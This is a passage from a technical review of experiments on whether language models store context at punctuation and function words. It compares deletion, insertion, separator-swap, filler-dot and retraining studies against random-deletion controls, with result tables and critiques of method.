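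If that is right, models can usually find the boundaries of well-formed sentences without punctuation, at least in a question of a few lines. This weakens the suggestion that deleting punctuation hurt accuracy on BABILong because facts ran into the surrounding prose, but only slightly, since a planted fact is unrelated to the sentences around it, unlike the sentences of an arithmetic problem. Hu and colleagues tested no long texts, so the strongest evidence in *LLM-Microscope* that punctuation plays a memory role, the larger drop in accuracy on BABILong, still comes from only four models and one benchmark.

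## Comparing these deletions with the deletion of random words

A model would do worse on almost any text with half its words missing. So the 5.8-point drop after deleting stopwords in *LLM-Microscope*'s BABILong test doesn't show whether stopwords matter more or less than other words. Matched random deletion provides a comparison by removing the same number of words at random from a second copy of the text.

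In the nurse example, deleting the ten stopwords leaves "nurse give patient sedative. scan, slept chair." Deleting ten words at random might leave "nurse did the sedative. the, slept in." Random deletion removes about four of the seven content words on average, so it should do much more damage than deleting the stopwords if only meaning matters.

If deleting stopwords hurts performance less than deleting random words, this fits the ordinary view that stopwords carry less meaning. They could still store context, but the experiment gives no reason to think so. If deleting stopwords hurts more, lost meaning is a poor explanation, and it becomes more plausible that the model uses stopwords to store context or that deleting them removes attention sinks. If both deletions hurt equally, the result is hardest to interpret. It suggests that stopwords matter more than their meaning would suggest, but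 doesn't explain why.

Random deletion also shortens the text by the same amount, so the remaining words move about equally far in both cases. This is useful because changes in position can hurt performance by themselves. *Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning* (2026) tested models on BLiMP, which checks whether a model prefers a grammatical sentence to an ungrammatical near-copy. Deleting function words lowered accuracy more than masking them did, and the paper attributes the difference to lost information about position.

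### Dropping words from the context of an LSTM

*Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away* (Khandelwal, He and colleagues, 2018) compared deleting function words with deleting the same number of random words, but in an older type of network, the LSTM (long short-term memory). An LSTM reads one token at a time and updates a single state of fixed size, whereas a transformer keeps a separate state for each token and uses attention to draw on earlier ones. A word from fifty tokens ago can therefore affect an LSTM's prediction only if some trace of it remains after fifty updates.

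They trained their networks on two small collections, about 0.9 million tokens of *Wall Street Journal* articles (the Penn Treebank) and 2.1 million tokens of Wikipedia. At test time they gave the model 300 tokens of context before each target word. They left the nearest 5, 20 or 100 tokens intact and dropped either all the content words or all the function words from the rest. They counted everything except nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs as function words. As a control for each deletion, they dropped the same number of tokens at random. The target words stayed the same, so the perplexities are comparable.

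Dropping the content words from all but the nearest five tokens of the newspaper text raised the model's perplexity by about 65 per cent, from 59 to roughly 97. Dropping the same proportion of tokens at random raised it by 17 per cent, to roughly 69. Dropping the function words raised it by about 15 per cent, to roughly 68, which was close to the result of randomly dropping as many tokens as there were function words.

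When the nearest twenty tokens were left intact, deleting content words still did harm on the newspaper text, but deleting function words did not. On Wikipedia, deleting content words did far more harm than deleting function words. Most of the 15 per cent increase must therefore come from the roughly seven function words between five and twenty tokens before the target. Word order also mattered mainly in nearby text. Shuffling words within a twenty-token window did substantial harm only in the most recent twenty tokens, and reordering everything more than fifty tokens back had almost no effect. Khandelwal and colleagues conclude that function words help the model keep track of grammar in the current sentence, while it represents distant text as little more than a rough topic.

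This result doesn't support the memory role, under which deleting function words should cause larger losses at long range, but it isn't evidence against that role in transformers either. An LSTM doesn't store token states for use at later tokens, yet deleting function words hurt its performance about as much as deleting random words. If a transformer shows the same pattern, that alone isn't evidence that it stores context at function words.

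The experiment does not measure the effect of commas in the newspaper text. The passages printed in the paper have no commas or ordinary full stops, only a marker at the end of each sentence, so the model apparently learned from text without this punctuation.

The random control is also less neutral than it seems. Content words make up slightly more than half of the text, so the control deletes about half of each class, whereas the main experiment deletes one class completely. If each word contributed separately to the loss, deleting half of each class would raise the loss by half the combined increase from deleting each class completely, and perplexity would rise by about 38 per cent. It actually rose by 17 per cent. The model evidently performs well when half the content words remain, perhaps because they still reveal the topic, and badly when all of them are removed. Part of the gap between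 65 and 17 per cent therefore comes from removing a whole class. Likewise, the equal losses for function words and random words don't mean that a typical function word is as useful as a typical word of any kind.

Khandelwal and colleagues also tested whether a gap in the text is disruptive in itself. For target words that had already appeared in the last fifty tokens, deleting the earlier occurrences raised perplexity by almost 9 per cent, while replacing them with other words raised it by up to 14 per cent. Because replacement did more harm than deletion in this model, the number of altered words is a poor guide to how much an edit will raise perplexity.

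They call all their losses upper bounds, because the models never trained on altered text and would probably have done better if they had. A comparison in their paper suggests the difference could be large. When they cut the context to the last thirteen tokens at test time, perplexity rose by 25 per cent. An LSTM that another group had trained with a thirteen-token context did only about 8 per cent worse than one with unlimited context. The two groups' training also differed in other ways, and cutting off distant text is not the same as deleting some of its words. Still, most of a loss at test time could be due to unfamiliar input. O'Connor and Andreas later examined this possibility by training transformers on altered contexts.

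### Deleting predictable words from prompts

For transformers, the closest experiments come from prompt compression. Companies that sell access to language models usually charge by the token, so researchers look for tokens that users can leave out. Many methods delete whatever a smaller language model finds easy to predict. Li (2023), in *Unlocking Context Constraints of LLMs*, proposed a method of this kind called Selective Context. It gives each token a self-information score, which is the smaller model's prediction loss measured in bits:

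$$I(x_t) = -\log_2 P(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

A token with a probability of one half scores 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 scores 10 bits. The method groups tokens into phrases, adds up the scores in each phrase and deletes the phrases with the lowest totals.

*Compressing Context to Enhance Inference Efficiency of Large Language Models* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2023) compared Selective Context with random deletion at five rates. The tasks were summarising, answering questions, continuing conversations and reconstructing the original text, using news articles, academic papers and chat transcripts. Each answer was compared with the one the same model gave when it had the full text. BERTScore compares the vectors that the language model BERT assigns to the tokens of two texts, and ROUGE-1 measures how many single words the texts share. A perfect match scores 1 on both.

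| Content deleted | BERTScore, least informative phrases | BERTScore, random | ROUGE-1, least informative phrases | ROUGE-1, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.931 | 0.899 | 0.714 | 0.666 |
| 35% | 0.915 | 0.886 | 0.679 | 0.629 |
| 50% | 0.900 | 0.873 | 0.642 | 0.576 |
| 65% | 0.881 | 0.860 | 0.557 | 0.522 |
| 80% | 0.866 | 0.847 | 0.464 | 0.450 |

At every rate, answers stayed closer to the original when predictable phrases were deleted than when the deletions were random. The advantage nearly vanished on ROUGE-1 at 80 per cent, a rate at which Li had also found little difference between the two methods with ChatGPT. Li and colleagues claim that selectively deleting half the content preserves the answers better than randomly deleting a fifth, but selective deletion scored only slightly higher on BERTScore (0.900 against 0.899) and lower on ROUGE-1 (0.642 against 0.666).

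BERTScore also makes all the differences look small, because even poor answers get high scores. *Text-Preserving Lossy Text Compression* (2026) used a language model to restore texts with deleted characters. When more than half the characters were missing, BERTScore levelled off near 0.86, although the restored text was largely invented. Scores from different papers aren't strictly comparable, but a score of 0.86 for random deletion probably doesn't mean the answers were nearly right.

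The two deletions may also have removed different amounts of text. In one example from Li and colleagues, deleting half the phrases removed only 43 per cent of the tokens, presumably because predictable phrases tend to be short. Li and colleagues say that the random baseline filters out the same amount of data, but they don't specify whether they measured this in phrases or tokens. If they measured it in phrases, random deletion removed more text, which would explain part of its disadvantage.

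It is also unclear which models these averages describe. Li and colleagues used seven models from the GPT, LLaMA and Vicuna families and say they averaged their comparison with the full text over all seven. But its figures are identical to those in Li's earlier paper, which tested only ChatGPT. The table above comes from a separate comparison, and they don't list the models used for it.

Even if the advantage is real, it comes from deleting predictable phrases, not function words specifically. Function words are usually easy to predict, but Selective Context often keeps a preposition and deletes the noun phrase after it. For example, it shortened a sentence about "ideal CL models in the real world" to "Ideal CL models in should deal domain shifts". *Parse Trees Guided LLM Prompt Compression* (2024) criticizes the method for keeping too many function words in a BBC news story. So the comparison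 can show that deleting predictable text does less harm than deleting random text, as one would expect if the harm comes from lost meaning, but it can't isolate what function words contribute.

### Random deletion in short and long prompts

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Prompt Compression for Large Language Models*, measured performance against correct answers instead. They are a different group from the one that proposed the function token hypothesis. They compared six compression methods with a baseline that picks words from the prompt at random. One of the six, LLMLingua, first chooses which worked examples to keep, then deletes predictable tokens piece by piece, recalculating the probabilities as the text shrinks.

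The table gives scores in per cent, averaged over GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini and Claude-3-Haiku, when the target was to delete half the context. The first four tasks have short prompts, and three of them come from BBH (BIG-Bench Hard), a collection of reasoning problems. The last four come from LongBench, a benchmark of long texts. F1 measures the overlap between a model's answer and the correct one.

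| Task | Measure | Intact | Random words deleted | Selective Context | LLMLingua |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | Accuracy | 33.7 | 3.0 | 17.9 | 29.7 |
| BBH, causal judgement | Accuracy | 64.8 | 55.6 | 61.6 | 50.4 |
| BBH, Boolean expressions | Accuracy | 51.6 | 46.8 | 48.0 | 52.8 |
| BBH, web of lies | Accuracy | 55.6 | 53.2 | 55.2 | 53.6 |
| LongBench, one document | F1 | 14.9 | 14.6 | 18.5 | 28.6 |
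| LongBench, several documents | F1 | 9.5 | 10.8 | 10.1 | 31.9 |
| LongBench, few-shot | Accuracy | 33.4 | 35.6 | 41.2 | 62.0 |
| LongBench, synthetic | Accuracy | 17.4 | 19.2 | 28.8 | 12.8 |

Random deletion almost eliminated correct answers on GSM8K. This is unsurprising, because an arithmetic problem is usually impossible to solve without its numbers. If a problem has three numbers and half the words are deleted at random, all three numbers remain only one time in eight. Stopword lists don't include numerals, so stopword deletion would look harmless by comparison even if it did considerable damage in some other way.

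On the long texts, deleting half the words at random changed the score by −0.3, +1.3, +2.2 and +1.8 points, so a small loss from deleting stopwords there would be very weak evidence about stopwords. Random deletion may have had little effect on the scores partly because the texts were redundant, or because it shortened the distance between the facts and the question. But the scores with the intact texts were already so low that they had little room to fall, and they also seem not to reflect some of the damage. When the researchers checked samples of answers by hand, the hallucination rate in long-text question answering was 0.33 with the intact prompt, 0.34 with Selective Context and 0.65 with random deletion.

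Some of the short tasks have a similar problem. Boolean expressions and web of lies have only two possible answers, so a model that guesses gets about half right. The scores of 51.6 and 55.6 per cent on the intact prompts therefore leave almost no room for a meaningful drop. The GSM8K baseline is also strangely low, since GPT-3.5-turbo scored 78.85 per cent with worked examples in the paper that introduced LLMLingua (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2023). These weaknesses don't explain the collapse on GSM8K, but they make the other comparisons with random deletion much less informative.

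### Articles and stopwords in compressed prompts

Jiang and colleagues removed the stopwords on NLTK's list from the GSM8K prompt, which contained worked examples. This cut the prompt from 2,366 to 1,882 tokens, or by about 20 per cent, and the accuracy of GPT-3.5-turbo fell from 78.85 to 76.27 per cent. They don't report a test that deletes the same number of random words, because their random baseline drops whole sentences or worked examples.

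Other results in the same paper suggest that random deletion might also have reduced accuracy only slightly. With one worked example and only 422 tokens, the model scored 77.10 per cent, slightly more than with the full set of examples minus stopwords. With no examples, it scored 48.75 per cent. Most of the long prompt was therefore unnecessary for the task.

How a deletion breaks up the text can matter more than how much it removes. When Selective Context cut the GSM8K prompt to 218 tokens, accuracy was 52.99 per cent, hardly better than with no examples. Keeping a selection of whole sentences, 230 tokens in total, gave 72.33 per cent. Distribution shift could explain the difference, since the whole sentences still read normally, but Jiang and colleagues suspect that Selective Context deleted essential reasoning steps. On BBH, Selective Context did better, scoring 54.02 per cent compared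 with 39.56 for whole sentences, so intact grammar does not always make up for the content left out.

The *Empirical Study* removed individual words from 500 short and 500 long questions. Deleting every "the" had almost no effect, but deleting "a" lowered performance. The paper calls this surprising because "a" seems to convey so little. It speculates that tokens for uninformative words could serve as registers, places where a model stores intermediate results. The idea comes from image models, which sometimes use patches of plain background this way.

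This is the same idea as the memory role, but the evidence for it is weak. "The" is usually much more common than "a" and just as uninformative, so if models used articles as registers, deleting "the" should do at least as much harm as deleting "a". "A" can also carry meaning. In "she earns 20 dollars a day", it means "per". The *Empirical Study* also reports that removing a single word did more harm in long texts, as the memory role would predict. Yet in its main results, deleting half of all words at random did practically no harm on long texts. Without a control that deletes the same number of words at random, we cannot tell whether the single-word losses are larger than those from deleting any other word as often.

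*Discrete Prompt Compression with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) trained a policy to decide which tokens to drop and applied it to a large set of instructions. The policy removed "a" in 98 per cent of cases, "of" in 89 per cent and "the" in 84 per cent. It also removed the token "ribe", as in "describe", nearly every time. This fragment isn't a function word, but a reader can easily restore it, which suggests that the policy learned to drop easily restored tokens, whatever their grammatical class. However, instructions are usually short and require little stored context.

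The most recent of these tests, by Chokshi, has no random control either, but it includes edits that delete almost nothing, which serve as a rough comparison for the deletions. The table gives the average similarity between GPT-4o-mini's answers to the original and edited prompts, which, as before, doesn't measure accuracy.

| Edit | Tokens removed | Similarity of answers |
|---|---|---|
| No real change | 0.9% | 0.97 |
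| Words reduced to dictionary form ("running" to "run") | 0.5% | 0.92 |
| Articles and auxiliary verbs deleted | 12.2% | 0.91 |
| Stopwords deleted, except negations and question words | 29.6% | 0.86 |
| Nearly everything but nouns, verbs, adjectives and numerals deleted | 35.2% | 0.85 |
| Long words replaced with shorter synonyms | 0.2% | 0.81 |

Reducing words to their dictionary forms leaves every article and comma in place, yet it changed the answers almost as much as deleting the articles and auxiliary verbs. Replacing words with synonyms changed the answers more than any deletion in the table, but many of the synonyms were wrong, such as "family" for "house", so lost meaning accounts for much of that effect. The dictionary forms are a better comparison because they remove little more than tense and number while making the text look odd. Answers can therefore shift this much even when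 no token that might store context is deleted.

### Why equal losses can have different causes

No published experiment seems to compare deleting stopwords or punctuation with deleting random words at the same rate in a current transformer. Such an experiment would take few resources and fill an obvious gap in *LLM-Microscope*, but its result could be ambiguous.

Suppose that random deletion lowers accuracy by eight points, six because facts are missing and two because the text is unusual. Deleting the same number of function words might also lower accuracy by eight points, with two from lost meaning, two from unusual text and four because the model can no longer read what it stored at those words. But the drop could also be eight points if the model stored nothing there, provided that text without function words is much more unusual for the model.

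It is unclear whether deleting function words or deleting random words produces stranger text. Models have seen headlines, notes and search queries that omit function words, as "nurse give patient sedative" does, but hardly anything like "Nurse did the sedative. the, slept in". If random deletion produces the stranger text, distribution shift should make it hurt performance more, which could hide a real memory role for function words. An experimenter could check this by using another model to score how improbable each version is and comparing only versions with similar scores.

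Random deletion also leaves more uneven gaps. When half the words are deleted at random, about a quarter of the gaps are at least three words long, whereas function words seldom occur in runs that long. The unevenness may matter, since *Text-Preserving Lossy Text Compression* found that texts with evenly spaced deletions were easier to restore than texts with random ones, as long as at least 70 per cent of the characters remained. That finding concerns deleted characters rather than words, but an experimenter could easily make the random deletions match the function-word deletions in their pattern of gaps as well as in their number.

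A stricter control would delete text that is as easy to restore as the function words, such as the predictable halves of set phrases or word endings like those that the learned compressor dropped. The experimenter could have a language model try to restore both versions and keep only the pairs that it restored equally well. If the versions also looked equally odd and had similar gaps, neither lost meaning nor distribution shift would easily explain a larger performance drop from deleting function words. The remaining candidate explanations would be that function words store context or act as attention sinks. Deletion can't separate these two roles because it removes both at once.

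## Inserting and swapping punctuation

In any deletion test, a model may do worse because it had stored information in the deleted token. Adding punctuation rules out this explanation because every original word and mark stays in the text. It also makes lost meaning a less likely cause, although a misplaced mark can change how a sentence reads.

An inserted comma normally leaves every state before it unchanged, since tokens can't draw on later ones. It can still affect how later tokens use those states, because it takes up some of the available attention. If a head puts 60 per cent of its attention on one comma and two equally good matches are added, each of the three gets only about 27 per cent. GPT-2 shows signs of such interference. *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* set many of the token states in a layer to zero and found that the model did well when the question mark's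 state was one of the few left. It did worse as more of the other states remained, perhaps because they drew attention away from the question mark. Extra marks could therefore disrupt a model's use of stored information without removing any of it.

A swap replaces one punctuation mark with another, so that "sedative." becomes "sedative;". This usually preserves the number of tokens and the position of every word. If a model only uses the mark as a spare position at the end of a sentence, most marks should work about equally well. Large differences in score between marks indicate that the model is responding to the specific mark.

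### Random punctuation in arithmetic problems

In *ArithmAttack*, Ul Abedin, Qamar and colleagues (2025) added full stops, commas, semicolons, colons, exclamation marks and question marks at random places in arithmetic word problems. They adapted a technique for adding punctuation to training data. The number of added marks was 10, 30 or 50 per cent of the number of words. At 30 per cent, the nurse example would gain about five marks and might begin "The nurse ; did not give the ! patient a sedative."

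They tested eight instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 1,320 problems from GSM8K and 180 from MultiArith, an easier collection. The models had to reason step by step before answering. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with simple means over the eight models in the last row.

| Model | GSM8K, intact | 10% | 30% | 50% | MultiArith, intact | 10% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
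| Mistral-7B | 42.1 | 41.6 | 37.8 | 36.4 | 73.9 | 72.8 | 71.1 | 65.6 |
| Mathstral-7B | 77.6 | 75.5 | 71.3 | 70.7 | 96.1 | 92.8 | 86.1 | 87.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 75.4 | 73.3 | 73.1 | 72.2 | 95.0 | 92.8 | 91.7 | 88.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.3 | 81.0 | 78.8 | 77.0 | 99.4 | 94.4 | 91.7 | 83.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 49.7 | 45.1 | 36.5 | 35.6 | 89.4 | 82.8 | 78.9 | 72.2 |
| Zephyr-7B | 23.3 | 18.0 | 18.0 | 10.1 | 37.2 | 22.2 | 16.1 | 12.8 |
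| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 61.1 | 56.0 | 52.7 | 49.4 | 97.2 | 94.4 | 85.6 | 83.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 73.8 | 73.8 | 70.4 | 67.2 | 93.9 | 90.0 | 92.8 | 88.9 |
| *Average loss (points)* | | 2.6 | 5.8 | 8.3 | | 5.0 | 8.5 | 12.4 |

At the highest rate, every model did worse on both benchmarks. On GSM8K, the two smallest models and Zephyr lost the most, between 12 and 14 points, while Llama-3-8B lost about 3.

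Ul Abedin and colleagues conclude that adding punctuation marks did more damage on GSM8K than on MultiArith in every model except Zephyr, based on the share of previously correct answers that turned wrong. But the average loss in percentage points of accuracy was larger on MultiArith. The two measures differ because adding marks also turns some wrong answers right. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, averaged over the three rates, about 10 per cent of all problems went from right to wrong and about 7 per cent from wrong to right. On MultiArith, the model had originally got only one problem wrong, so there were almost no wrong answers to correct.

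Much of this switching may have little to do with punctuation, since Hu and colleagues saw 7.5 per cent of answers switch when nothing had changed. The net loss is therefore the better measure of harm, though it can hide how unstable individual answers are. *perturber* (Tran, 2026), which describes a tool for making small edits to prompts, gives an example in which swapping easily confused words barely changed overall accuracy but altered around fifty answers from each model.

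Some of the loss could come from changes in meaning. An exclamation mark after a number can denote a factorial, and a full stop can separate a number from the thing it counts. Ul Abedin and colleagues checked for this with a program that compares the meanings of texts, which rated the altered problems as 100 per cent similar to the originals. The program probably ignores punctuation, so this score is weak evidence that the meanings stayed the same. Still, people would have little trouble with most of the altered problems, so lost meaning seems unlikely to explain a drop of eight points.

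The scoring may have slightly exaggerated the drop. A script extracted the final answers, and a manual check found that it missed a correct answer in 9 per cent of Mistral's GSM8K responses and 12.8 per cent of Zephyr's MultiArith responses. For most of the other models it missed no more than 3 per cent. If the extra punctuation made the models less likely to finish in the requested format, some correct answers would have counted as wrong.

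The experiment has no condition that inserts something other than punctuation. If extra commas hurt performance because models use punctuation to store context or absorb surplus attention, they should do more harm than the same number of stray letters. If commas hurt only because they make the text unusual, stray letters should do at least as much harm.

### Insertion in newer models

No study appears to have repeated this test with ordinary punctuation alone on models from 2026. *Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models* (2026) inserts punctuation and digits together, so the effect of the punctuation cannot be isolated.

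*On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* (2025) tested noise characters rather than ordinary punctuation, but it also tested whether changes in tokenization cause the harm. Qwen3-30B scored 94.1 per cent on clean GSM8K problems with the normal split and 93.5 per cent when words were split at random points. Performance dropped steeply only when the text contained noise characters, so unusual splitting explains little of the harm in a model this strong.

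Tran describes quotation marks, spaces and line breaks at the edges of a text as the most disruptive of eleven families of edits. A language model judge rated all of these edits as preserving the meaning. They don't interrupt any clause, so they can't cause a model to store half a clause where it would normally store a whole one. Tran suggests that they do harm by shifting the position of every later token, but this explanation applies only to marks in front of the text. Tran doesn't report accuracy figures for these edits.

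### Changing the character between examples

*A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* varied only the character that separates the worked examples in a prompt. The researchers tried a line break and 29 other characters, including commas, full stops and symbols such as "&" and "#". They tested four open models on three multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU, ARC-Challenge (school science) and CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge). They tested GPT-4o on MMLU only.

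The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy in per cent and the range between them. The last column gives the range when a line added at the start of the prompt specified which character separated the examples.

| Benchmark | Model | Lowest | Highest | Range | Range with separator named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Llama-3.1-8B | 33.7 (ampersand) | 52.0 (line break) | 18.3 | 17.5 |
| MMLU | Gemma-2-9B | 30.8 (question mark) | 60.2 (exclamation mark) | 29.4 | Not tested |
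| MMLU | Qwen2.5-7B | 40.1 (dollar sign) | 65.0 (exclamation mark) | 25.0 | 15.7 |
| MMLU | Llama-3.1-70B | 64.2 (closing bracket) | 80.2 (exclamation mark) | 16.0 | 16.5 |
| MMLU | GPT-4o | 33.0 (question mark) | 78.6 (at sign) | 45.6 | Not tested |
| ARC-Challenge | Llama-3.1-8B | 41.9 (ampersand) | 47.7 (line break) | 5.8 | 6.4 |
| ARC-Challenge | Gemma-2-9B | 59.2 (question mark) | 69.7 (line break) | 10.5 | Not tested |
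| ARC-Challenge | Qwen2.5-7B | 47.0 (full stop) | 48.8 (dollar sign) | 1.8 | 6.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | Llama-3.1-70B | 67.2 (opening bracket) | 69.8 (backtick) | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 22.3 (question mark) | 51.4 (exclamation mark) | 29.1 | 46.4 |
| CommonsenseQA | Gemma-2-9B | 65.0 (question mark) | 81.4 (line break) | 16.4 | Not tested |
| CommonsenseQA | Qwen2.5-7B | 77.6 (underscore) | 82.6 (exclamation mark) | 5.1 | 2.1 |
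| CommonsenseQA | Llama-3.1-70B | 35.0 (question mark) | 74.9 (exclamation mark) | 40.0 | 17.9 |

These ranges are very large for a change of one character, but each is the gap between the best and worst of thirty separators, so a single outlier can account for most of it. Excluding the question mark, Gemma's scores on CommonsenseQA all lie between 79.0 and 81.4 per cent. GPT-4o scored at least 61 per cent on MMLU with every separator except the question mark and the colon. On MMLU, the standard deviation across separators was between 4 and 6 points for the open models and 9 points for GPT-4o.

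The prompt format may also have made the models unusually sensitive. It put nothing, not even a space, between each question and its answer or between the separator and the next example. The researchers weren't trying to get the best scores, and some of these models score much higher on MMLU in more conventional formats. By contrast, *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) found that replacing the spaces in a prompt with tabs had only a minor effect, and it treats different kinds of edits as largely interchangeable sources of noise.

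The results for ordinary marks are hard to explain if the separator is only a place to store the preceding example. Exclamation marks and question marks both end sentences, yet all four open models scored 14 to 29 points higher on MMLU with the exclamation mark than with the question mark. The full stop is far more common than either, so models have had the most practice with it, but they scored 4 to 17 points lower with it than with the exclamation mark. A question mark after an answer may mislead the models by suggesting that the answer is in doubt.

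Familiarity alone doesn't explain the ranking of separators either. Line breaks usually separate examples, and they were the most frequent of the separators the researchers counted in Tülu, a public collection of training conversations. The line break did well in most cases, but on MMLU the exclamation mark beat it by 6 points in Gemma and by nearly 13 in Qwen, although exclamation marks seldom separate exam questions. If distribution shift is the cause, it must depend on something more specific than how common a separator is.

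### What changed inside the model

*A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* uses a dictionary task to test how the separator affects a model. The prompt lists pairs of keys and values, and the model has to give the value for one key. Llama-3.1-8B scored from 0 to 95 per cent depending on the separator. The correct key's "attention score" was 25 per cent higher with a line break than with a space.

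These scores come from feature ablation, which removes part of the input and measures how much the output changes. They are not attention weights. The result shows that the model's answer depended more on the correct key when line breaks separated the pairs. This would happen if the model stored each pair at the line break, but also if the line break just made it easier to tell where one pair ended and the next began. Copying the model's state at a line break from one prompt into another could distinguish between these explanations, but the paper doesn't include this test.

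### Which remedies helped

Naming the separator in the prompt raised the average score in all nine combinations of model and benchmark that the researchers tested. The largest gains were on CommonsenseQA, where Llama-3.1-8B rose from 29.9 to 57.8 per cent and Llama-3.1-70B from 52.2 to 77.8. On MMLU, Qwen gained 14.2 points and the two Llama models about 3 each. (The paper's summary reverses the labels for the MMLU scores with and without the added line.)

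The gains on CommonsenseQA may have little to do with the separator, because the added line also described the task as multiple-choice questions with answers. On MMLU, the line replaced an existing task description, so the smaller gains there better isolate the effect of naming the separator. Naming the separator improved average performance but did not reliably make models less sensitive to the choice of separator. The range narrowed in only five of the nine combinations, and for Llama-3.1-8B on CommonsenseQA it grew from 29 to 46 points.

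Choosing a good separator is simpler. Averaged over the three benchmarks, the line break scored 12.2 points above the mean across separators for Llama-3.1-8B and 7.0 points above it for Gemma. For Qwen, the exclamation mark scored 5.3 points above the mean.

The researchers also fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on conversations with randomly varied separators and concluded that this didn't help. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, varying the separators lowered MMLU scores by about 2 points and raised ARC-Challenge scores by about 3. Surprisingly, the choice of separator mattered little after either kind of fine-tuning. MMLU scores varied across separators by 1.2 points after ordinary fine-tuning and 2.2 after fine-tuning with varied separators, far less than the 16 to 29 points for the other open models. Perhaps ordinary fine-tuning had already removed most of the sensitivity, as distribution shift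 would predict. But the paper gives no scores for this model before fine-tuning, so the model may never have been very sensitive.

### Rows of dots that improve accuracy

Extra punctuation can also help. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, trained small transformers with 34 million parameters on an artificial problem called 3SUM. The input is a list of vectors of digits, and the model must decide whether any three of them add up to zero in every place, ignoring tens:

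$$x_i + x_j + x_k \equiv 0 \pmod{10}$$

For example, the list 01, 10, 73, 27 has a solution, because the first digits of the last three numbers add up to 10 and so do the second digits. With twelve vectors of three digits each, models that had to answer immediately were right 66 per cent of the time, which is close to guessing, while those with a long row of dots between the problem and the answer were right 100 per cent of the time. In a second task, matching pairs of disguised numbers, the dots raised accuracy from 78.7 to 93.6 per cent.

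The models learned to use the dots only after suitable training, in which half of the examples had worked steps in place of the dots. These steps showed the sums of pairs of vectors, which a model can compute all at once because none depends on another. Models trained only on dots stayed at about 71 per cent on a slightly longer version of 3SUM, no better than without dots. Worked steps that depended on one another didn't teach the models to use the dots either.

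This training demonstrates a method in which the model uses each dot to add one pair of vectors. The next layer can then check whether a third vector cancels the sum. To test whether the dots' states held useful results, Pfau and colleagues froze all but the last attention layer of a trained model and retrained that layer to answer with fewer dots. Accuracy rose with the number of dots and reached 98 per cent when the model had 60 per cent of the dots.

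A model can use a dot in 3SUM to compute something the text doesn't contain, such as the sum of two vectors. This differs from the memory role, in which punctuation stores what the text already contains, and a model could do either without doing the other.

Some large models can now use dots to improve their answers without training designed for the purpose. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) put rows of dots, numbers or letters between a question and its answer, and included five worked examples in the same format. DeepSeek V3 improved from 54 to about 72 per cent on questions such as the age at which Mozart died plus 93. On short systems of equations, it improved from 31 to 61 per cent and Kimi K2 from 18 to 36 per cent. Qwen 3 480B gained slightly on one task and not at all on addition.

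Brauer and colleagues found that the dots helped only when they came after the question, as one would expect if the model uses them to work on the question. To test whether the answer depended on the model's states at the dots, they copied the states at 100 dots from one problem into another that added the same number to a different fact. On average, the first problem's answer rose from about 96th to 11th place in the model's ranking of possible next tokens for the second problem. It became the model's answer in 13 per cent of cases.

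The states at meaningless tokens can therefore hold information that later tokens use, which makes the memory role of punctuation more plausible. However, the tokens were in long rows after a question, and letters and numbers worked about as well as dots. The result shows that large models can use spare positions, but not that they store a finished clause at an ordinary comma.

### Why a memory role remains possible

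Inserting strange punctuation can lower accuracy at least as much as removing punctuation does. Hu and colleagues describe removing all punctuation and capitals from clearly worded text as nearly harmless, with a loss of about 1 point. In *ArithmAttack*, adding marks equal to 10 per cent of the words lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 2.6 points, and adding 30 per cent lowered it by 5.8. The nurse example has 3 marks for 17 words, so if the test questions are similar, these rates add roughly as many marks as Hu and colleagues removed. The two studies used mostly different models and benchmarks, but there is no sign that removing marks is worse than adding them. A drop of a few points after deletion therefore isn't strong evidence that the deleted marks stored anything.

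Distribution shift is the simplest explanation for both results, but the memory role can also explain them. If a model has learned to summarise a clause at the comma that ends it, a comma inserted mid-clause may hold an incomplete summary, which later tokens may attend to instead of the complete one. Similarly, if a model has learned to store information at line breaks but not at ampersands, replacing a line break with an ampersand would remove a storage site even though a token still fills that position. Insertion and swap tests rule out only the simplest version of the memory role, in which any mark would work equally well in any place.

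None of these experiments tests whether adding a mark helps when it gives the model a place to store a finished clause, as we would expect from the memory role. *ArithmAttack* placed its marks at random in short problems, and the separator study changed marks between examples. A better test would take long passages with few commas and add commas either at the ends of clauses or in the middle of them. If commas at the ends of clauses improved recall, and did so more at greater distances, this would support the memory role. However, these commas also make a text look more normal, so the experimenter would have to show that the gain grew with distance even when the two versions were equally probable under another language model.

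## Training models on text that has been stripped

Most of the experiments so far used altered text to test models trained on ordinary text, so the unfamiliar input could explain part of the drop in performance. A retraining control, which trains and tests a second model on stripped text, can measure that part.

The control compares three scores. If *A* is the ordinary model's score on intact text, *B* is its score on stripped text and *C* is the retrained model's score on stripped text, the test-time loss has two parts:

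$$A - B = (A - C) + (C - B)$$

Retraining recovers the second part of the loss, *C* − *B*, but not the first, *A* − *C*. The usual explanation is that the deleted words carried information found nowhere else in the text.

The best-known version of this control comes from image recognition. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) compares techniques that estimate which pixels matter most to a network. Researchers had often checked such estimates by removing the top-ranked pixels and measuring how far accuracy fell, but accuracy could also fall because the altered images were unlike those in the training set. The paper's method, ROAR (remove and retrain), removes pixels in the same way from the training and test images and trains a new network from scratch.

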